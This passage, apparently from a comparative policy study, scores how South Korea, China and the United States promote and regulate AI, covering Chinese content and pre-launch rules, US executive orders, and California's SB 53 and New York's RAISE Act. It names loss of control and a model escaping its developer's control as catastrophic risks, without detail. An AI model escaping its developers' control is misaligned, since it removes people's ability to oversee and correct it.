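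South Korea's 2019 AI strategy set targets for 2030, and in 2020 the government budgeted about 290 billion won for companies to build AI training data. The science ministry then shared the lead with other bodies. The ministry gains a point for 2025–26 because it now runs the main programme and allocates the computing that the contest teams need. The extra point for discipline is less certain because it depends on counting elimination from a contest as punishment for poor performance.

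The regulatory score is higher than Amsden's picture of Korea might suggest. The Fair Trade Commission fined Naver in 2020 for favouring its own services in search results. In 2025 it fined SK Telecom and two rivals for collusion, although they said they had followed guidance from the telecoms regulator. Courts also overturn official decisions. Park cites a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that cancelled a sanction against Facebook, which had already won in the lower courts by 2020.

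South Korea's constraint score is 3 on paper and 2 in operation. The Act imposes duties concerning severe risks and fines for ignoring orders, but the ministry has suspended the fines. The law firm Cooley reads the Act as allowing the ministry to suspend a service that threatens safety, which would raise the paper score to 4. A score of 3 seems more defensible, because the ministry can issue orders only after a violation, and a developer might complete every required step and still release a dangerous model. Domestic coverage is nil, since no Korean model appears to meet the threshold.

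Because of the tie in 2022, the test makes no prediction about South Korea on its own. But South Korea had a higher developmental score than Japan in 2022 (6 against 5) and now has a higher constraint score on paper (3 against 2), the opposite of the usual prediction. This is weak evidence, because the developmental scores differ by only one point and the Korean duties cover no domestic model. In operation, both countries have a constraint score of 2. South Korea will move ahead when the grace period ends, unless the ministry extends it or Japan brings its own penalties into force first.

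## China: state direction of AI with binding rules on content

South Korea's duties on severe risks apply to no Korean model so far. China's binding rules apply to every major Chinese developer before it opens a service to the public, but they mostly concern the text and images that models produce rather than severe risks. China also has much more frontier AI development to regulate than Japan or South Korea. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. By then DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were all developing frontier models.

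### Which of Johnson's types fits China?

Johnson's plan-ideological state values planning and state ownership for their own sake, and China's planning system has origins that fit this type. The law firm WilmerHale, in *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026), traces the country's five-year plans to the Soviet Union and counts 14 of them since 1953. In March 2026 the legislature codified the system in a National Development Planning Law. But Japan, Johnson's model of a developmental state, also published plans, so a better marker from Johnson is whether officials drop policy instruments that fail.

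Scholars disagree about whether China is a developmental state. Gordon White grouped it with South Korea and Taiwan in an edited volume, *Developmental States in East Asia* (1988). In *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy* (2021), the economist Barry Naughton argues that effective industrial policy began only after much of China's fastest growth. He adds that China is betting on new technologies in its recent programmes, whereas Japan and South Korea mostly built industries that richer countries already had. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022) that the developmental label no longer fits because the Communist Party now puts its political security before growth.

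For AI, plan-rational is the better of Johnson's two labels. The main developers are private companies that compete hard, and officials have rewritten AI rules that could have slowed them down. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes a system that looks centralised but in practice relies on local innovation and regional competition. The number of rival developers now counts against the view in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (Wu and Liu, 2023), which was that China would have something closer to a state monopoly. Wu and Liu expected this because China has limited competition in infrastructure such as energy.

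Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai still identify something missing from Johnson's model. His developmental state put economic development above every other goal, whereas China also gives priority to security. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) cites a clause in the generative AI rules that commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security." In China, security includes the party's control of public information, which was a priority long before chatbots existed. If Johnson was right that a plan-rational state struggles to notice harms outside its goals, China is likely to act quickly on political content and slowly on other dangers from AI.

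### Plans, funds and rival cities

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI plan that called for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for a first set of AI laws and safety assessments by 2025. That November the science ministry assigned Baidu to work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on city management, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech.

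State money went to far more companies than these four. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), count 9,623 AI firms that received a total of $184 billion from government venture funds between 2000 and 2023. A newer national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) had invested in a first batch of projects by October 2026, according to the business news outlet Caixin.

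Cities compete to attract the same companies. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. This competition can waste money, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, has tried to contain it. In July 2026 the agency cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in a national computing network over five years and warned against everyone rushing to build at once, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong news service.

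The AI Plus initiative concerns the use of AI more than its development. The State Council's August 2025 document sets a target of more than 70 percent penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 target as putting AI into 90 percent of the economy, which is broader than the document's wording. The draft five-year plan for 2026–2030 made AI Plus a top national priority.

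No Chinese ministry has the role in AI that MITI had in Japanese industry. The planning agency coordinates AI Plus, the industry ministry oversees many of the companies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides whether a public AI service can launch. American export controls also limit the advanced chips that these agencies can direct to a favoured developer.

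### Does the state discipline its champions?

Between late 2020 and 2022 the government acted against some of the internet companies it had helped to promote. In November 2020 regulators stopped a share sale in which Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had expected to raise more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for forcing merchants to choose between it and its rivals. The food-delivery company Meituan paid a fine of 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct. The CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app days after Didi listed in New York, and later fined the company 8 billion yuan over its handling of data.

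The campaign was severe, but it differed from the discipline that Amsden described in South Korea, where firms lost support if they failed to export. The Chinese authorities punished Alibaba, which had succeeded, for how it used its market power. None of these companies lost state support for missing an AI target, so the campaign is evidence of competition enforcement but not of discipline in Amsden's sense.

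The motive is also contested. Alibaba had restricted its merchants, and competition authorities elsewhere were investigating large platforms at the same time. But the action against Ant came days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation of technology companies swings between leniency and harsh crackdowns, partly because lower-level officials follow signals from the top leadership. The swing back to leniency was visible in February 2025, when President Xi Jinping met business leaders including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

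On either reading, the campaign is strong evidence against a simple version of the prediction that a state protects its national champions. The government accepted large losses at companies it had chosen to lead in AI. But it was acting on concerns about competition, finance and data, and it could react differently to a dangerous AI model.

### Rules on what AI services may produce

The first of the main rules on generative AI covered deep synthesis, meaning algorithms that create or alter text, images, sound or video. Three agencies issued it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect in January 2023. Providers must verify users' identities, label content that could mislead people, and tell users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also file details of its algorithm with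 the CAC.

Interim measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023. They ban content that would subvert state power, divide the country, endanger national security or promote terrorism, along with pornography and harmful falsehoods. As Wu and Liu explain, providers must also keep records, report illegal content to the authorities and cut off service where the rules require it.

Before launch, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm. This is the strongest duty, and officials apply it to almost every general chatbot. A filing is legally less than a licence, but a company cannot lawfully open such a service without filing. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. Officials were therefore willing to delay a company that the state had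 chosen as a champion in 2017.

A 2024 technical document indicates what the assessment involves. Developers had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a model could not pass by refusing all political questions. Developers also had to reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample from it was illegal or harmful.

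*TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, classes one of the four main standards for generative AI as mandatory and three as recommended. But if officials use a recommended standard to judge filings, a developer effectively has to meet it to launch.

The mandatory standard supports the labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add a label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata label and mark content that appears to come from AI. A user can ask for a file without the visible or audible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

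Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026 and put AI into a national statute on cybersecurity for the first time. The new AI article commits the state to supporting research, computing and training data, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it places no duties on developers. The change to penalties has more practical effect, because an operator that fails to stop banned content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases.

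The CAC's most recent major rule addresses emotional harm. Since 15 July 2026, companies that offer AI companions have had to warn users who show signs of dependence and show a reminder to anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break, according to the University of Cologne. A company must pass a security assessment when it launches such a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The final rule is stricter for children than the draft was, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety.

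The authorities enforce these rules. The CAC had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, officials took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. The campaign totals combine scams, fake celebrity videos, unfiled services and political material, so they are poor evidence of how often the CAC blocks a major model. Refused filings are harder still to count, because the CAC's published list includes only the services it has accepted.

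### Why the final rules were softer than the drafts

The CAC published its draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final text came out in July with large changes:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of products for the public | Services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
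| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| After banned output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem, including by retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | No separate fine; existing laws, warnings and suspension |

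The draft's requirement that all training data reflect "core socialist values" would have been especially burdensome. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* explains that early Chinese models had learned partly from foreign websites containing material that China censors, so complying could have set companies back by months.

The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final text, including the planning agency and the industry, science and education ministries. Bodies responsible for growth therefore had a direct say in it. Chun and colleagues write that Chinese AI rules generally emerge from repeated consultation with officials, academics, companies and think tanks. This resembles Evans's embeddedness, although in China nobody can campaign openly against the finished rule.

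The AI companion rule changed in a similar way. Concordia AI reports that the December 2025 draft covered all "human-like" AI, while the final rule covers only services that provide continuous emotional interaction. The final rule also replaced a duty to have a person take over in a crisis, such as when a user talks about suicide, with a more general duty to act.

Industrial goals therefore weakened the rules, as people usually predict from Johnson's distinction, but mainly by making them easier to comply with. The government kept the power it cared about most, which was to check a public chatbot before launch and to suspend it afterwards.

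### Severe risks: mostly standards and promises

Cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI are current concerns for Chinese developers. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported in July that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Z.ai is the company in which three cities had invested.

| Status | Measure | Bearing on severe risks |
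|---|---|---|
| Binding | Generative AI measures | Ban some dangerous content, such as content that endangers national security |
| Binding | Science and technology ethics review | Requires review during development of certain AI applications |
| Standard | Guidelines for AI emergency response | Refer briefly to frontier risks |
| Guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | Covers misuse of open models and loss of control |
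| Voluntary | Company safety commitments | Signatories promise to test for and reduce risks |

The binding measures cover severe risks only marginally. A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb would probably break the content rules, but a service can refuse such questions and still run on a model capable of planning an attack. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports that the 2023 ethics rules require reviews during research and development. The rules single out algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems used where safety or health is at stake, but contain no general test for the most capable models.

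Below these rules, the CAC has relied on TC260, a technical standards committee. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. In September 2025, the committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covered loss of control and misuse of open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that the framework is not binding, though it could preview later standards and possibly regulations. The committee issued a third version in September 2026.

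China's more formal standards still contain little on frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found only a brief reference to them in the emergency guidelines. A new AI safety standards group met for the first time in March 2026, and its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance," according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). The group's priorities for the year included AI agents, safety guardrails and ways to grade the security of applications.

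Company promises have had some effect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot restricted the help its Kimi model gives with offensive hacking. No published rule on severe risks required either step. If officials privately asked for these steps, the constraint score would not reflect those requests.

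The rules have a larger gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The generative AI measures regulate services offered to the public in China, so someone who downloads a model can run it privately, remove its safeguards and never deal with the CAC. Webster argues that the government wants both open models and control over them and has not yet decided how to balance the two. The Jamestown Foundation expects that the government may introduce "tiered governance," which would treat models differently according to their risk.

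Export controls could arrive first. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list that China bans or restricts from export. Under the proposal, 14 of the 40 would be banned and 26 would need a licence, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The rules would control which technology Chinese companies could export, whereas MITI controlled which technology Japanese companies could import. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that the government can stop technology from leaving, even if it does not intend to now. An export licence meant to protect a technological lead is not a safety rule, so a dangerous model could remain legal within China.

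Official language on AI safety has changed faster than the rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that AI safety appears in a five-year plan for the first time, and in September 2026 its newsletter reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects earlier statements, including a call for early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control." MIRI is an American institute that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, so it has a reason to look for such statements. Official attention is still uneven. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a central government white paper that highlighted the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and weapons uses, but did not mention AI in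 its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber risks. Concordia AI adds that government bodies had raised AI-driven biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

### The unfinished AI law

A national AI law could turn these concerns into legal duties, but the government has been promising one for years. The State Council planned to submit a draft to the legislature in 2024 (Akin Gump, *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, 2024) but did not. The 2025 plan had only a vague line about legislative work for AI development. The 2026 plan included a promise to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI," according to the South China Morning Post.

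The legislature was more cautious. In March 2026 its chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). On 3 November an official of the planning agency said again that the government would speed up a basic, comprehensive law, and Caixin confirmed the next day that China still had no such law. Three days later the legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that it also ratified an agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization. That agreement is no substitute for duties on Chinese developers.

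Academic drafts show how far a law might go. One from 2024 would require developers to get a licence for activities on a "negative list" and only to register others. If the list included models with dangerous capabilities, the state could stop them on safety grounds. But the planning agency, which leads much of the promotion of AI, is also one of the bodies speaking for the law, and officials have had this draft for more than two years without adopting its licence system.

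### China's scores

| Item | To end of 2022 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Named substantive goals | 2 | 2 |
| Money for chosen firms or projects | 2 | 2 |
| Pilot agency | 1 | 1 |
| Discipline of supported firms | 1 | 1 |
| **Developmental score** | **6** | **6** |
| Arm's-length regulators | 1 | 1 |
| General rules in place of guidance | 1 | 1 |
| Competition enforcement against favoured firms | 2 | 2 |
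| Judicial review | 1 | 1 |
| **Regulatory score** | **5** | **5** |

China gets one point for discipline because some programmes set performance conditions. In 2018, for example, the industry ministry invited companies to take on AI tasks with set targets and later judged the results. There is no clear case of officials withdrawing support from an AI company that missed its targets. On the regulatory side, China has specialised regulators, but political leaders can direct them. Courts hear challenges to officials but do not often rule in the challengers' favour.

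China's regulatory score is probably too high. Two of its five points come from the fines on Alibaba and Meituan, and the test counts a politically directed penalty the same as an independent one. Without those two points, China's developmental score would exceed its regulatory score by three points instead of one.

The two constraint scores are much further apart:

| Harm | Paper score | Operating score | Domestic coverage |
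|---|---|---|---|
| Political content and social stability | 4 | 4 | All major developers with public services |
| Severe risks | 1 | 1 | Companies that choose to follow guidance or make commitments |

The Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI safety, but this is a weak argument for giving China a 2 on severe risks, because the article assigns tasks to the state and not to companies. Even Japan's AI Promotion Act requires companies to cooperate.

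China is a predominantly developmental state with the strictest possible score when content rules are counted, which contradicts the usual prediction that such states regulate less strictly. It fits the prediction if only rules on severe risks are counted. Neither result gives much support to the developmental score as a predictor, because South Korea also had a developmental score of 6 in 2022, yet its rules on severe risks score 3 on paper, against China's 1.

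The difference between China's two scores is more informative, because the country and its institutions are the same in both cases. It supports the view that a state with strong levers can constrain companies quickly, but only does so for a harm that its leaders already regard as a threat. China's leaders saw political content as such a harm before generative AI existed, so China had no delay like Japan's. One-party rule explains that priority better than industrial policy does, because Japan and South Korea also promote AI but have no comparable system of political checks on chatbots.

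China could extend its pre-launch checks to severe risks without waiting for the AI law, by adding tests for dangerous capabilities to the standards that officials use to judge filings. This would be harder than adding questions to a list, because testing whether a model can break into a network takes specialised staff and realistic targets. The tests might also come too late, since a developer may have released the model for others to download before filing to offer a public service.

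## The United States: Johnson's model regulatory state turns to industrial policy

The US federal government has no power like China's to check an AI service before launch, and relies on voluntary tests of the world's most capable models. California and New York have gone further by passing laws on severe AI risks. These laws carry fines and cover OpenAI, Anthropic and other large American developers, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027.

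Johnson used the US federal government as his example of a regulatory state, so his distinction should work well here. But his critics think the government was never as hands-off as he described. Since 2022, it has also openly chosen industries to support.

### The hidden developmental state

American governments promoted industry long before Johnson wrote. Wade (2017), in *The American paradox*, traces this support to 1791, when Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, proposed tariffs, subsidies and public purchasing to help American manufacturers catch up with Britain's. Average tariffs on industrial goods stayed above 30 percent until the 1930s. Wade credits later military projects with civilian nuclear power, computers and the transistor.

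The sociologist Fred Block gave this argument its usual name, the "hidden developmental state." In *Swimming Against the Current*, Block (2008) argued that Washington had greatly expanded its capacity to help private firms commercialise new technologies, even while free-market ideas dominated politics. He doubted that these programmes would stay effective, because party politics kept them out of public debate. In *Revisiting the Hidden Developmental State*, Block, Keller and Negoita (2024) found that the programmes had since multiplied and received considerable new money from the Biden administration, but that most voters still didn't know about them.

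The best-known example is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It had only about a hundred staff and $3 billion to spend when Fuchs studied it, through more than fifty interviews, for *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*. Before 2001, a programme manager in its microelectronics office typically brought leading academics together to suggest new directions, then gave seed money to themes that several of them shared. The manager made them exchange results at workshops and vouched for the work to other funders. After 2001, managers more often connected academics and start-ups with established suppliers, and persuaded rival firms to share knowledge at invitation-only meetings. DARPA could therefore influence a technology's direction without choosing a winning firm.

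The political scientist Linda Weiss centred *America Inc.?* (2014) on national security. According to Lachmann's *Understanding the American State* (2014), she argued that the military creates demand for technologies that do not yet exist, and that federal money created and still subsidises the American venture capital industry. Lachmann objected that she assumed money sooner or later produces innovation, although decades of federal cancer research had yielded little. Weiss's *Re-emergence of Great Power Conflict and US Economic Statecraft* (2021) added that rivalry with China had revived the security agencies' efforts to keep the technological lead.

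These writers show that Johnson's contrast was too sharp, though he had already called the Department of Defense the American counterpart of MITI. They do not show that American and Japanese industrial policy worked in the same way. Wade himself calls the American version "distinctly different from the East Asian kind," because its agencies mostly build networks of firms and laboratories, and networks of competitors easily break up. MITI could deny a company the dollars it needed for imports, whereas a company that loses a DARPA contract can look for private money, which is plentiful in AI. Prabhakar and colleagues put US private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion, about twelve times China's.

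Hidden industrial policy may also affect safety rules differently from open industrial policy, because officials who deny having an industrial goal cannot easily cite it as a reason to reject a safety rule. Once Washington began to announce its goals, officials could cite them more easily.

### Industrial policy in the open

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to subsidise factories, and created a 25 percent tax credit for investment. It let the Commerce Department choose the recipients. In November 2024 the department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion, the largest award to a single company, and planned to pay it in stages as Intel met milestones.

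The Trump administration replaced this arrangement in August 2025. It used $5.7 billion of unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a defence chip programme to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, about 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. By Amsden's standard of discipline, the state now has less power over Intel as a shareholder than it had as a provider of grants. The deal gave the government no seat on the board and required it to vote with the board on most matters. It also cancelled the government's rights to share in profits from, or recover, the $2.2 billion it had already paid.

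Policy on AI itself became more ambitious at the same time. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes more than 90 actions on subjects such as data centres, government use of AI and exports of American systems. In November 2025 President Trump signed the Genesis Mission order, which directs the Energy Department to build a shared AI platform for science and demonstrate a first working version within 270 days. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order lets agencies share federal scientific data with companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

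Export controls are the strongest federal power over the AI industry. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The government has sometimes bargained over these controls, as in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there. A further rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

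The export controls reduced Nvidia's sales, which shows that Washington will restrain a national champion when it sees a threat to national security. China's government likewise restrained its own companies over political content. But an export licence does not make a model safer for Americans, and a company can sell the same chip at home without one.

### Federal safety policy from 2023 to 2026

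President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the only federal duty so far aimed at severe risks from frontier models. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the finished model and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

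Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that makes it a crime to refuse certain government requests for information. The department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly, but never finalized it. The order required developers to disclose their test results but not to fix any problems they found.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI and remove barriers to its development. In June, the government's AI Safety Institute, which had signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

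In early 2026 the government used its power as a customer against the limits a developer had set on the use of its models. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked these measures in March. The dispute complicates the theory that states with strong levers will constrain companies quickly, because a government can also use its levers to remove a constraint.

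The administration then became more interested in testing. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, citing its hacking ability, and some officials publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, attributes the decision to reported concerns from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead," according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the delay led to a cut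 in the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

He signed the revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It sets up a process in several steps:

- agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks;
- the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models";
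- a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- the developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

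Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but argues that it builds substantial machinery, and describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House said it had finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A secret framework might influence developers a good deal, but outsiders cannot check whether any company has delayed or changed a model because of it.

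### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has been more coercive. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer of 2026, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. In October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

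The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, a familiar regulatory method. This power could matter for frontier safety because a company that publishes a safety promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers. But the power does not require a developer to make such a promise or to assess severe risks. The inquiry is therefore evidence that existing law gives the federal government some leverage over AI companies, but not that there is a binding federal rule on frontier safety.

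### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government avoided binding rules of its own and also tried to stop the states from making them. In 2025 the administration supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, backed by a threat to withhold federal funds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The department has since intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026).

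Members of Congress have proposed a trade, in which federal duties would replace some or all of the state ones:

| Proposal in 2026 | Duties on frontier developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June | Audits twice a year | Suspends laws on AI development for three years |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care; government power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

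The House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The 269-page draft included audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) that it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

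The Senate draft goes furthest of these proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted the government to be able to stop a model's release. That power would raise the federal constraint score to 4 on paper, but Congress had passed none of the proposals by early December.

Their prospects changed on 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027 and can then hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, but a new law still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the vote gives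 little mandate for any particular safety rule.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

U.S. states had together passed one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to a count cited by Migineishvili and colleagues. Most of these laws deal with particular uses, such as hiring or fake images. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead apply to frontier developers and address severe risks.

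| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's signature | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main coverage | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; register with the state |
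| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm in one of several ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A large developer must explain in its framework how it tests for these risks and what it does about them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which the public may never see. The law bars retaliation against employees who report a serious danger.

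Smaller companies that train a model above the compute threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but the fines apply only to the large developers.

The weakness of this approach is that the company writes its own framework, so California can fine a developer for breaking its promises or lying about its risks, but not for promising too little. Neither state can block a model. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

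Still, SB 53 already binds domestic companies, and the RAISE Act will do so from January. Their threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as South Korea's. No South Korean model appears to reach it, but by the estimates Park cites, OpenAI and xAI have both trained models well above it. The same threshold can therefore restrain a country's own industry or only foreign firms, depending on where the developers are.

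### Why the states acted first

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and the state depends heavily on their employees' taxes. If governments protect local industry, we would expect California to be among the last to regulate AI.

That interest influenced the laws. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut down their models. He signed SB 53 a year later, after an expert panel had recommended focusing on transparency and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of severe harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to a version close to California's law. Both states regulated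 their industry, but only after removing the provisions it disliked most.

Concern about AI risk does not seem widespread among state governments. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that the reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks, which they discussed only briefly.

The legislative process is a better explanation. In California and New York, one party controls the governorship and both chambers, while most federal bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. States are also not responsible for competing with China, as the federal government is, so their lawmakers have less reason to worry that a safety rule will set the country back. And a developer cannot escape either state's law by moving its headquarters unless it also gives up a very large market.

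Party matters too, since Democrats control both states and Republicans controlled the federal government when the laws passed. But Republican senators voted overwhelmingly against the moratorium, so support for the states' right to regulate AI is wider than support for these two laws.

### Did industrial policy weaken federal safety rules?

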